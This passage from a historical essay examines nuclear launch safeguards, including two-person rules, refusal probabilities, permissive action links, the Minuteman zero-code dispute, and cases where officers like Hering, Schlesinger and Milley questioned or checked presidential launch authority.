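| 0.1 | 0.81 | over 99% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 80% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 37% | 3% |

If each person independently refuses with probability 0.1, a chain of five people who must all act stops the order about 41% of the time, while the ten officers of a Minuteman squadron stop it less than 1% of the time. Requiring both members of a crew to act makes a rogue vote unlikely, and requiring votes from only two of the five crews keeps most refusals from stopping the launch.

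Whether refusers can stop the launch also depends on how they are spread across the crews. Six who make up three whole crews cannot stop it, but four could if each were in a different crew, because only one crew would be left to vote.

### Collusion and shared doubt

The figure of 1 in 100 billion depends on the assumption that officers act independently. The Fletcher Committee considered this "not appropriate when considering the actions of people in similar environments". It had no systematic data, but pointed out that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts. It was equally sceptical of the tiny failure probabilities that engineers quoted for the missile's equipment, because the chance that the engineers had overlooked the worst failure mode was probably much higher.

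Collusion can greatly increase the risk. If each of the ten officers on duty has the same 0.001 probability of wanting to launch without orders, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of them does. If that officer had a one in a thousand chance of persuading the three others he needed, the risk would be about 1 in 100,000, a million times the earlier figure. These numbers are invented, but they show that one officer persuading others can be a far greater risk than four officers separately deciding to start a war.

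Each crew consists of a commander and a deputy, and the difference in rank makes it easier for the commander to persuade the deputy. The safety rules partly address the danger from senior visitors. They let one officer sleep while a visiting commander is in the launch centre only if the visitor has had no access to the Air Force's studies of unauthorised launch and does not know the current unlock codes.

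Doubt can also spread between officers, which makes a Minuteman squadron more likely to stop an order and people in series less likely to. Suppose each officer still refuses 10% of the time, but they all refuse or obey together. A Minuteman launch then fails 10% of the time instead of less than 1%, so a squadron's officers have their best chance of stopping an order when they share doubts. Five people in series would also stop the order 10% of the time, down from 41%, because the extra people no longer add separate chances of refusal.

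Such doubt could spread quickly, because the 1961 design gave the five centres a protected voice line that one crew could use to tell the others that something seemed wrong. The crews would also have seen the same news before their shifts, so they might all doubt an order that arrived on a quiet day.

Training makes launch officers more likely to obey together. Wiese describes monthly sessions in which all crews practise war orders, codes and the weapon system, with more study during shifts. Officers who have rehearsed the same response to the same kind of message for years will probably give it when a real one arrives.

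### Why the votes do not check the president

Members of a two-person team must stop an unauthorised act, and missile crews must inhibit an unauthorised launch. A valid presidential order authorises the launch, so neither duty applies.

Captain Mark Wullschleger, who trained missile crews, told Wiese that positive control has to work despite any obstacle. Officers who refuse to launch are one such obstacle. The Air Force deals with them by screening out likely refusers, spreading control over five crews, letting other crews override an inhibit, and keeping an aircraft ready to launch the missiles if the crews on the ground do not.

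The rule is therefore a strong check on a rogue crew. A faction without the codes would have trouble launching anything even if all five crews in a squadron supported it. The Air Force has deliberately kept the rule from being a check on the president. There is a reasonable case for this, since missile officers know too little to judge most orders, and an enemy could try to recruit one of them if one refusal could ground a squadron. But the same design would help someone trying to entrench himself in power if he could get a valid order sent, because he would need only two willing crews out of the five.

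The Fletcher committee looked at only the bottom of the decision chain. At the end of its report, among matters outside its charter, it asked what the chain above the launch control officer was and whether anyone had taken similar safety measures there.

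## Permissive action links and other code locks

The two-person rule works best when both people serve the same government, but on NATO's European airfields around 1960, American soldiers often guarded bombs on aircraft manned by allied pilots. The United States developed a coded lock called the permissive action link (PAL) to keep control of those bombs.

### One sentry and a loaded bomber

Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos, toured American weapons sites in Europe with members of Congress in late 1960. At a base in West Germany, he noticed German fighter-bombers loaded with American nuclear bombs. He asked the young American soldier on guard what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*,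 took this account from a documentary in which Agnew recalled the visit decades later. In another version, the soldier said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

In September 1962, Congressman Holifield, whose committee made the tour, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the United States had "just a token custody" of some weapons. Speaking at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he said he feared that part of an allied army might seize them in a "Colonel's Revolt". American custodians were badly placed to prevent that because, at allied air force sites in April 1962, they did not control entry to the fenced areas where armed aircraft and missiles stood, and they relied on local troops to deal with intruders.

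During the 1960 tour, Agnew had suggested an electronic lock, with Americans holding the master control. The weapons laboratories started work on one almost at once.

### Kennedy's order

President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those assigned to American units. Kennedy chose the broadest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

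| Option | Weapons covered | Estimated cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
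| 5 | Option 4, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Wiesner thought the choice depended on what the locks were for. They might stop one deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirement for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Restraining the president was not among these aims. Existing safeguards dealt at least partly with the deranged individual. Wiesner did not think the available equipment could fully protect a seized weapon, because that would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. But he was confident that the locks would deter troops from using the weapons they held without permission.

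Any level of command could hold the lock codes. In an emergency, Wiesner wrote, officials could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then hand over a usable weapon as readily as he could without the lock. A PAL therefore restrains that officer only while someone above him withholds the code.

Lemnitzer accepted the locks for weapons that foreign troops might reach, but he did not want the government to rush them onto weapons that only American troops held. He worried that if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications, those troops might be left with weapons they could not use. His concern was reasonable, since Holifield's committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. Holifield had pressed for the locks, but he too thought Kennedy had gone further than necessary by including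 weapons on American ships.

Many officers also resented the suggestion that the government could not trust them. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin writes that the generals eventually accepted the locks because they could place locked weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The name "permissive action links" was also a concession, as it sounded less restrictive than the laboratories' earlier term, "prescribed action links".

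Installing PALs took far longer than Wiesner had estimated. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, so Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without Kennedy's permission. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still lacked PALs in 1974. According to Bellovin, the army and air force of one of those countries apparently confronted each other over the weapons that year.

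### How a PAL works

The engineering details are secret, but the government and former weapons designers have published the main principles. The lock is a coded switch that interrupts circuits needed to arm the weapon. Entering the right code closes the switch, which lets the crew arm the weapon but does not by itself fire it.

Some early weapons had mechanical combination locks instead, which blocked access to a part that the crew needed to reach. Later versions allowed split knowledge, in which two people each know half the combination. This extends the two-person rule from physical access to information, since neither person can open the lock alone even if nobody is watching.

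Newer PALs also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The actual limit is not public, but if it were ten tries and the code were random, someone guessing a four-digit code would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success before the weapon was disabled. The chance would be 1 in 100,000 with six digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve.

A strong code is of little use if an intruder can reach the circuits behind it. Designers buried the lock inside the weapon and later added protection against tampering. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes systems that can detect an attempt to tamper with a warhead and disable its critical components. It also describes "command disablement", which lets people disable a warhead deliberately. Guards about to lose a weapon could use this instead of shooting at the weapon, which is less dependable.

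One weapons designer compared the difficulty of bypassing a PAL to that of removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. The Department of Defense claims only that PALs "delay" a deliberate unauthorised detonation. Outsiders cannot test either claim. A delay might be enough if it gives troops time to recover the weapon.

Published accounts describe the following types. They do not mention a Category E.

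| Type | Main features |
|---|---|
| Combination lock | Mechanical, with three digits and later four, which two people could split |
| Category A | Electromechanical switch for missiles, with four digits (five by some accounts); crews entered the code with a portable device |
| Category B | Similar switch for bombs, which allowed entry from the cockpit; operators could also relock the weapon or change its code, and later models limited the number of tries |
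| Category C | Six digits and limited tries; possibly just a later model of Category B |
| Category D | Six digits, with different codes for training, for disabling the weapon and for unlocking different groups of weapons |
| Category F | Twelve digits, with otherwise similar functions to Category D |

The newer locks came into use slowly. As late as 1981, about half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks, according to Bellovin. The change to multiple codes let headquarters unlock a chosen group of weapons with one message and leave the rest locked.

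### Safety devices and locks on launchers

A PAL is a security device meant to prevent unauthorized use of a weapon, while the weapon's safety devices are meant to prevent accidental detonation. One safety device, the strong link, keeps electrical energy away from the detonators until it receives a particular signal. Another, the weak link, fails early in a fire or similar accident, so that the weapon can no longer go off.

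The strong link responds to a "unique signal", a pattern of 24 bits that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A random string of 24 bits would match it about once in 17 million attempts, and a single wrong bit locks the device. The pattern is unclassified because, unlike a PAL code, it does not have to be secret, only improbable enough that lightning or a short circuit is unlikely to reproduce it.

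Other locks act on the missile or bomber rather than the warhead. The Department of Defense lists a Positive Enable System, which requires a code before an intercontinental missile can launch, and a Code Enable System for bombs and cruise missiles. When B-1 bombers stood alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs in their weapons before take-off, but the aircrew needed another code to use the weapons.

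If someone steals a warhead, a PAL goes with it, but a lock on the launcher stays behind. The lock's location matters less when a missile crew wants to fire without orders, since either lock can stop a crew that does not have the code.

### The dispute over eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in American silos. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision on PALs for them until officials had considered a feasibility report. Minuteman launch centres did have an enabling panel, which became the subject of a long dispute.

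Bruce Blair (2015), a former Minuteman launch officer, maintained that the code on this panel was 00000000 until 1977. The panel had eight small wheels for setting digits, and the launch checklist required crews to make sure that all the wheels were at zero before they enabled the missiles. Every crew knew the code, so it gave no protection against them.

The Air Force denied this in a 2014 document for Congress. As Blair quotes it, "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

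Blair answered with the Air Force's technical manuals. The June 1973 edition gave the wheels' setting "under normal conditions" as 00000000, and a picture shows all eight at zero. That alone does not show what crews would have done in a war, but the launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering a different code. A crew member just turned the enable switch 45 degrees. The March 1978 manual was the first since 1962 to mention an unlock code, and its checklist included a step for inserting one before turning the switch.

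The Air Force's statement could still be true in a narrow sense. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the launch equipment. The equipment may have stored this code, and the zeros may have been only a neutral setting on the wheels. Blair would not have accepted that reading, but even if it is correct, he was right on his main point, that before 1977 the launch centre already contained everything the crew needed to enable the missiles.

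Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, accepted that the code was all zeros but objected to calling the Minuteman panel a PAL. The panel controlled the missile, while a PAL is part of the warhead. The government had also introduced PALs because of concerns about allies and captured weapons, not about its own launch officers. Bellovin was not surprised that the Pentagon had neutralised a lock on its silo missiles, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction might prevent a launch. Claims that every American warhead had the code 00000000 are therefore wrong, but Blair's evidence about the Minuteman crews is strong.

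### Rivet Save

The change in 1977 came from a programme called Rivet Save. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles and bombers, wanted to save money by cutting the number of missile crews. The remaining crews would have to go on alert more often, so the command decided to let one officer sleep during a shift. Blair says that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had ignored it.

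A sleeping officer cannot watch his partner, so the command modified the launch centres to "prevent unauthorized launch of the nuclear-armed Minuteman ICBM while one crewmember slept", according to its official history for 1977, which Blair quotes. The Air Force first removed the enable code from the centres, which ended their "independent launch capability". It then installed a new panel that could enable the missiles only after the crew entered an unlock code, which would arrive in the emergency action message with the launch order.

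Bellovin had suggested instead that the new panels were officials' quick reaction to an article Blair published in 1977 about the physical risk to missile silos. The article may have added pressure, but the command's own history is better evidence of what the panels were for.

Rivet Save is a documented case of a technical lock making up for a weaker human rule, though the two safeguards address different risks. The rule the Air Force relaxed had two officers watch each other, which can stop one of them from acting alone but offers no protection if both want to launch. The lock was a better barrier against collusion. After 1977, all ten officers on duty in a squadron could have conspired and still lacked the unlock code.

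The new arrangement depended on keeping the crews from producing a valid order themselves. Blair told Burr that two Minuteman officers could once have composed a complete, authentic-looking launch order for the whole missile force. Burr reports this only as Blair's claim, and it is hard to check. If Blair was right, locks on the missiles solved only part of the problem, because someone able to issue convincing orders could have got other crews to launch.

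### American submarines

The US Navy kept code locks off its missile submarines for much longer. Mel Lyman, a retired captain who worked on the programme, explained its reasoning in an article published by the Naval Submarine League. Launching a submarine's missiles was so complex, and needed so many people, that the Navy considered a lock redundant. The weapons were also less likely to be captured than those at a European airfield, and no foreign pilots sat beside them. Communicating with a submerged submarine is difficult, so requiring an outside code creates another way for a valid launch to fail.

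In 1992, after the Cold War had ended, a commission under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick recommended that the Navy lock up a critical component of each submarine's launch system and send the combination only with a launch order. The Navy chose the captain's key as the component to lock up. Since 1 October 1997, the key has been kept in a safe that the crew cannot open until it receives a launch message and works out the combination from a value in that message.

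On shore, the team that sets the combination works in two groups, each of which knows only half of it. The designers also took care that the lock would not prevent an authorised launch. The safe has two locks with the same combination, either of which will open it, in case one fails. The Navy required that the new system neither lengthen the launch message nor delay the launch.

Lyman insists that the purpose was not to stop a rogue crew, since the commission considered fears of one unfounded. He says the country could accept slightly less readiness after the Cold War, and that the combination gives the captain a second sign that an order is genuine. The crew already compared one code with a sealed card. Now the combination must also open the safe, and separate organisations prepare the two sets of values. Lyman's confidence in submarine crews is unsurprising, as he had served in submarines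 himself. Whatever the commission's motive, the lock does stop a crew from launching without orders, even if its members agree to do it. Before 1997 they could have launched without any code from shore.

The lock did not change the crew's veto, since any of the four people in the launch procedure can still refuse after the safe opens.

### Britain's choice

Britain did not use code locks, even on its bombs. Jones reported in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, for the BBC programme *Newsnight*, that Royal Air Force crews armed their nuclear bombs by turning a bicycle lock key. The bombs themselves had no other security. According to the UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms nukes completely operationally independent*, this arrangement lasted until Britain withdrew its last air-launched bombs in 1998.

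Officials had proposed PALs, but the armed services resisted. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious to suggest" that its officers might defy clear orders, according to an account of the broadcast by the World Socialist Web Site (2007), a partisan outlet. According to the same account, Britain deliberately lets its submarines launch missiles without an order from London, so that the deterrent survives if an attack destroys the government. Britain relies on the crew to notice if a member goes rogue.

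The UK Defence Journal reports that a British submarine commander can launch with his crew's support and without any transmitted code. Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record, records that when Lord Kennet asked that year whether British Trident missiles would have coded locks, the minister declined to discuss the details.

SIPRI describes a British "two-man rule" under which the prime minister and a senior deputy must both transmit the launch request to the submarine. But because there is no code lock, the crew would be physically able to fire without that request, whether acting on its own or out of loyalty to an overthrown government. A usurper in London could not disable the weapons by withholding a code.

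### Who gains from a code lock

PALs are "a practical way to improve presidential control," according to the newspaper of the laboratory that developed them (*Sandia Lab News*). Before the locks, that control depended heavily on the character of commanders. A general who served under Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command in the early 1960s, worried that Power was unstable and could launch the force himself under certain conditions. If headquarters keeps the codes, a field commander cannot do this with locked weapons, even if all his subordinates follow him.

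A code lock takes the power to enable a weapon from crews and commanders and gives it to whoever holds the codes. It works the same way for a lawful leader and a usurper. If rebels seize an air base while the lawful government still controls the codes, they can guard the bombs, threaten to damage them or bargain with them, but they would have great difficulty detonating one. If the rebels instead seize the headquarters and the codes, the lock works against officers loyal to the old government, even if those officers still have the bombs.

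The United States offered its PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. According to Bellovin, the Soviets turned it down because they preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The offer made sense if Washington feared a rogue Soviet officer more than the Soviet government. If the Soviets had accepted, the locks would also have strengthened whichever faction controlled Moscow.

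Code locks can give the people who send the codes a veto that most missile crews lack. In the earlier model of a Minuteman squadron, each officer refuses with probability 0.3, and a valid order still succeeds about 80% of the time. If the unlock code can come from only one command post, which also refuses with probability 0.3, the chance of a launch falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or about 56%. A refusal at that post would also stop every other squadron that needed the code.

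Backup command posts weaken this veto. If three posts each hold the code, any one can send it, and each has an independent 30% chance of refusing, then at least one will send it about 97% of the time, which raises the chance of a launch back to 78%. Governments keep backups because an enemy might destroy the main headquarters, but the backups also let a ruler go around an officer who refuses. The locks could check the ruler only if he needed codes from people he could not replace or bypass.

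## Whether anyone can refuse the ruler's order

American presidents took sole authority over nuclear weapons to restrain their generals. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. President Truman replied that nobody was to drop another without his express permission. The historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed for Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), doubts that Truman had known the second bomb would follow the first so quickly.

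Under the current Department of Defense instruction on nuclear safeguards (3150.02, December 2024), the president "is the sole authority for the employment of U.S. nuclear weapons". In *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, Dumbacher counts sole authority among the past reforms meant to stop rogue commanders, whereas current proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike.

### After the president decides

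The Congressional Research Service states that the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He can choose a prepared plan or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for a new one. The steps described earlier (his conference with advisers, the check on his identity, the coded message and the crews' launch procedure) do not include a vote on his decision.

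Many people assume that the defence secretary must agree to a launch, but William Perry, who held the post from 1994 to 1997, said that his agreement was not needed. He said he could have told a president that he was making a serious mistake, but only if the president had called him. Wellerstein guessed that if anyone could question the president, it might be the secretary, and a former missile officer told Radiolab much the same.

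The confusion is understandable, because ordinary military orders do pass from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander of the forces concerned. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, is not in that chain. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he belonged to the "chain of communication". In a launch, he would help authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its implications.

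The head of Strategic Command has more ways to resist an order. He presents the options, has his own lawyers and would have to prepare any strike that isn't already planned, so he can slow down a president who wants a new one. He has much less power to delay a prepared strike with silo-based missiles. Bombers fall in between because they are no longer kept loaded with nuclear weapons, and ground crews would have to fetch and load the bombs before a strike.

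### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's nuclear authority, the first by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Kehler (2017), in *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, told the senators that officers must follow legal orders from a proper authority and must question, and ultimately refuse, illegal ones. The law of war applies to nuclear weapons as to any other weapon. A strike must serve a military purpose (necessity), aim at military targets rather than civilians (distinction), and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain (proportionality).

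*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing transcript, shows that the duty to refuse an illegal order is uncertain in practice. Senator Todd Young asked what standard an officer should use, and whether an order would be illegal only if no reasonable person could think it proportionate. Kehler could not say. Brian McKeon, a lawyer and former Pentagon policy chief, knew of no strict standard, since courts rarely see such a case.

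Kehler added that lawyers had already reviewed the strikes on the president's menu. Their review can cover the targets and weapons but not the president's reason for choosing a strike at a particular time. Officers therefore have less to object to when the president picks from the menu, even if he has no good reason to strike.

The witnesses and other experts also disagree about whether starting a nuclear war would be illegal in itself. McKeon argued that the Constitution requires Congress to authorise a war with another nuclear state unless that state has attacked or is about to attack. If he is right, an officer could refuse a first strike on the ground that Congress had not approved it. The Conversation's *If Trump wants nuclear war, virtually no one can stop him*, by a former diplomat, argues that no law prohibits a pre-emptive strike on North Korea. The Congressional Research Service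 likewise finds no legal barrier to first use apart from the laws of armed conflict. An officer who refused on constitutional grounds would be risking his career over an unsettled legal question.

The exception for an imminent attack makes refusal harder still. Kehler agreed that a president facing one has almost absolute authority. He distinguished tactical warning, when sensors detect an attack under way, from strategic warning, when intelligence indicates that one is coming. He conceded that nobody had precisely defined strategic warning. A president could hardly invent missiles in flight, because NORAD and Strategic Command would see the same data, but a claim to have secret intelligence about an attack next week would be much harder to check. Ron Rosenbaum points out in *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011) that no rule requires the president to prove such a claim to anyone.

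Senator Ron Johnson asked Kehler what he would have done about an order that had skipped the usual process. Kehler said he would have replied, "I have a question about this," and "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly.

McKeon said that if a commander refused the order, the president would probably tell the defence secretary to order the commander to comply. If that failed, the president would have to replace either the secretary or the commander, which McKeon thought would cause a constitutional crisis. President Nixon did something similar outside the military in October 1973, when he wanted the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, the deputy also refused and Nixon removed him, and the third official in line complied.

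A president can weaken a veto by replacing officers who refuse, even when most officers would refuse. If each successive commander independently refuses with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one of the first n complies is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five commanders and 65% for ten. A president in a hurry probably couldn't get through ten, and with each dismissal more people would learn what he was trying to do. Refusal at the top is therefore best understood as a delay, which may be long enough for the president to reconsider or for others to intervene.

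General John Hyten, who led Strategic Command in 2017, said that if an order was illegal, he would tell the president so, the president would ask what would be legal, and the two would work out other options. That is plausible if the president is willing to listen.

### What a launch crew can judge

McKeon said the system is designed so that a 23-year-old officer in a launch centre does not have to judge whether an order is legal, because the top generals and the secretary should carry that burden. Kehler wanted crews to be completely confident that their superiors had already settled the legal questions. In theory, crews also have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but the people who run the system intend that they should never need to.

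Besides the codes, a crew has one clue to whether a launch order is genuine. A former missile crewman interviewed for the National Security Archive said he would normally expect earlier messages to raise the force's alert level before a launch order came. An order without such messages should therefore seem odd, but crews also trained for sudden orders. Blair practised launching on warning of an attack about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

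Those records also show that officials doubted whether anyone higher up could judge a sudden warning. In 1979 William Odom, a White House aide, argued that the sensors were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack and recommended cancelling the option to launch before the warheads landed. Another critique from the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but argued that policy should not force him to. In November 1979 NORAD received a false warning of a Soviet attack. The option remained in place, and in a real alarm of this kind an officer who asked for more information might get none before the deadline.

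John Bordne, a veteran of an American missile squadron on Okinawa, claims that his crew received a launch order by mistake in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and refused to carry it out. The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) reported his public account. According to a summary on the forum MetaFilter (2015), Captain William Bassett noticed that the alert level was one step below the level for imminent war and that several targets were in countries that were not involved. He asked for confirmation and received the same message, then demanded that his superiors either raise the alert level or stand the missiles down.

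Other Okinawa missile veterans told *Stars and Stripes* later in 2015 that the incident Bordne described had not happened, and nobody has produced a document that confirms it. If Bordne is right, the order did not come from the president, and the captain refused it because it did not fit what he knew, not because he thought it unlawful.

### Submarine B-59

Vasily Arkhipov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war the day before the supposed Okinawa order. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were tracking the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. The American crews did not know it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The submarine was very hot, its batteries were low, and it had lost contact with Moscow.

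Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper. Savitsky thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down, talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

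Orlov described a consultation rather than the vote in the popular version, in which three officers had to agree and only Arkhipov refused to fire. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky gave the order. In a 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired past the conning tower. He thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and dived to fight.

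The rules are also in dispute. Formally, the captains needed permission from Moscow to use the nuclear torpedo, but some of them remembered looser spoken instructions before they sailed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not ordered anyone on B-59 to fire it. Without permission, the captain would have been acting on his own, and Arkhipov was restraining a subordinate of Khrushchev rather than Khrushchev himself. Arkhipov's rank and presence on the submarine made him hard to ignore.

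### Harold Hering's question

Major Harold Hering flew rescue helicopters in Vietnam before he began training as a missile officer in 1973. He told Radiolab that he was satisfied with the checks on crews. A class discussion of pre-emptive strikes made him wonder about the checks on the president, so he asked the instructor about them after the lesson. The instructor told him to put the question in writing.

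Hering wrote that he had "a degree of doubt" about whether he might someday have to launch weapons on "an invalid, unlawful order". He said he would turn his key, but with a conflict of conscience, because he would be placing blind faith in one man's judgement. The Air Force took him out of training about six days before graduation. Officers told him he had no need to know the answer. One offered to tear up the letter and forget the matter, but Hering declined.

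He lost his flight status, his security clearance and his promotion. An Air Force board recommended his discharge, and after he had used up his appeals the service forced him to retire. He became a long-distance lorry driver.

General Russell Dougherty, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, later gave a different account. He wrote that Hering had repeatedly promised to turn the keys but added conditions each time, such as that he must think the order legal or be convinced that a launch was morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he had only wanted to hear that some check existed. His letter supports him, at least on his position when he first asked, but does not settle what he said during the hearings.

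The Air Force was concerned about deterrence. Sonya McMullen, a missile officer from 1997 to 2001, explained that the threat of retaliation works only if an enemy believes crews will fire when ordered. That is a reason not to let crews judge a president's sanity, but it doesn't explain why the Air Force could not describe the checks on the president to an officer with a high security clearance. The simplest explanation is that there was no legal check to describe. Blair, who studied the system for the rest of his career, told Rosenbaum that nobody had yet answered the question.

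### Schlesinger in August 1974

While Hering was fighting his case, the defence secretary seems to have had similar doubts. Nixon, under threat of impeachment, was drinking heavily and liked to mention his power to kill tens of millions of people. In Radiolab's version, he told two congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and 60 million people would be dead in 20 minutes. In Rosenbaum's version, he told a dinner party that 70 million would be dead in 25 minutes.

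Within weeks of Nixon's resignation, the *Washington Post* of 22 August 1974, quoted by the commentary site Pearls and Irritations, reported that James Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had kept watch to make sure that no orders reached military units "outside the normal chain of command". Later accounts go further. In the Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*, the historian Gil Troy writes that Schlesinger ordered the chiefs to ignore any White House military initiative that lacked his signature.

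The early reports do not show that nuclear war was Schlesinger's main concern. Time quotes the journalist Seymour Hersh, who described a worry that Nixon might refuse to leave office and call on troops to surround Washington. On that reading, Schlesinger was guarding against a president who used soldiers to stay in power, and later writers shifted the focus to nuclear weapons. According to the History News Network, the only evidence that Nixon or his staff considered military resistance is Schlesinger's own remarks.

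Nobody has found a written instruction, which is why the Watergate historian Stanley Kutler doubted the story. Troy replied that nobody would have put such an order on paper. He also suspected that Schlesinger had leaked the story, which would make Schlesinger the source of much of the evidence. The Department of Defense's official history accepts that Schlesinger made sure Nixon gave the military no improper orders, but that is a much looser claim than saying he ordered the military to ignore the president.

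Officials did record other nuclear instructions from the same days. The State Department's *Editorial Note* says that President Ford sent Schlesinger a memorandum on 9 August, the day Ford took office, putting into effect standing instructions for using nuclear weapons in a national emergency. Eisenhower had begun the practice. The memorandum documents the president's formal authority that week, but the evidence for the check on it comes from recollections and newspaper reports.

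If Schlesinger did give the order, he could argue that troop movements required his signature because such orders normally passed through him, but he had no such claim over a nuclear launch. His instruction would have worked only if the officers who received Nixon's order had chosen to call him first, and nobody tested whether they would.

### Milley in January 2021

On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd attacked the Capitol, Milley met the senior officers of the Pentagon's war room. According to Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril*, as retold in The Japan Times (2021), he told them that if they received an order to attack, including with nuclear weapons, they were to "do the process" and consult him first. He asked each officer to agree aloud and considered their answers an oath. *Peril* describes him as knowingly "pulling a Schlesinger".

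Milley gave a more modest account under oath that September. He said he had called the meeting to refresh the staff on existing procedures after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, phoned him about President Trump's state of mind. He said he had told her that only the president could order a launch but that others took part in carrying it out, and that Milley was not qualified to judge the president's mental health.

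The two accounts agree about most of what happened but differ on whether Milley added anything to the procedure. If the officers promised only to include him in a conference he was already supposed to join, he gained no veto. If they promised to hold an order until he had spoken to the president, he had put himself in the chain of command without legal authority. The officers in the room could have held an order for a while, because they write and send the launch message.

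Milley had also called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021 to ease Chinese fears of an American attack. Neither call blocked an American order. *Peril* reports that Milley promised to warn Li if an attack was coming. Milley testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack and that defence department officials knew about the calls. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January, denied authorising the second.

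| Case | What someone tried to stop | On what ground | Did the ruler order a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okinawa, 1962 (disputed) | A launch on a mistaken message | The order did not fit the alert level | No |
| B-59, 1962 | A captain's reported plan to fire | Arkhipov's rank and advice; the formal rule is disputed | No |
| Hering, 1973 | Nothing; he asked about future orders | His oath as an officer | No |
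| Schlesinger, 1974 | Orders that Nixon might give | His place in the ordinary chain of command | None known |
| Milley, 2021 | Orders that Trump might give | His role as an adviser | None known |

No public evidence shows that any ruler has ordered a nuclear launch since 1945, or that anyone has ever refused a real order to launch, so we can't estimate from history how often officers would refuse. Two senior American officials did take precautions against a launch order from a president they distrusted, though neither had the legal power to stop him. Both relied on subordinates' willingness to call them before acting.

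### The formal rules elsewhere

Most other nuclear states also give the decision to one person, at least formally. The Soviet Union was unusual in spreading its launch terminals among three officials.

| State | Who formally decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The prime minister | Submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if the government has been destroyed |
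| France | The president | The chief of the defence staff has the order carried out |
| China | The Central Military Commission, under its chairman | Other members of the commission, whose say in a launch is unknown |
| India | A political council chaired by the prime minister | An executive council under the national security adviser gives advice and carries out orders |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The armed forces, which run the weapons |
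| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | A command body that he appoints, and a provision for automatic strikes |

In Britain, the officer with the most room to refuse may be a submarine commander whose prime minister is dead. Each prime minister, on taking office, handwrites a letter to the commander for that situation, which can reportedly tell him to retaliate, hold back, use his own judgement or join an allied navy. If the letter tells him to use his own judgement, the decision is his. Because British submarines have no code lock, he and his crew are physically able to launch or hold back.

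In India, a council authorises the use of nuclear weapons, but the prime minister appoints the ministers who sit on it, so they are poorly placed to outvote him. The separate storage of warheads is probably a firmer check, because scientists and soldiers from different organisations have to bring the parts together.

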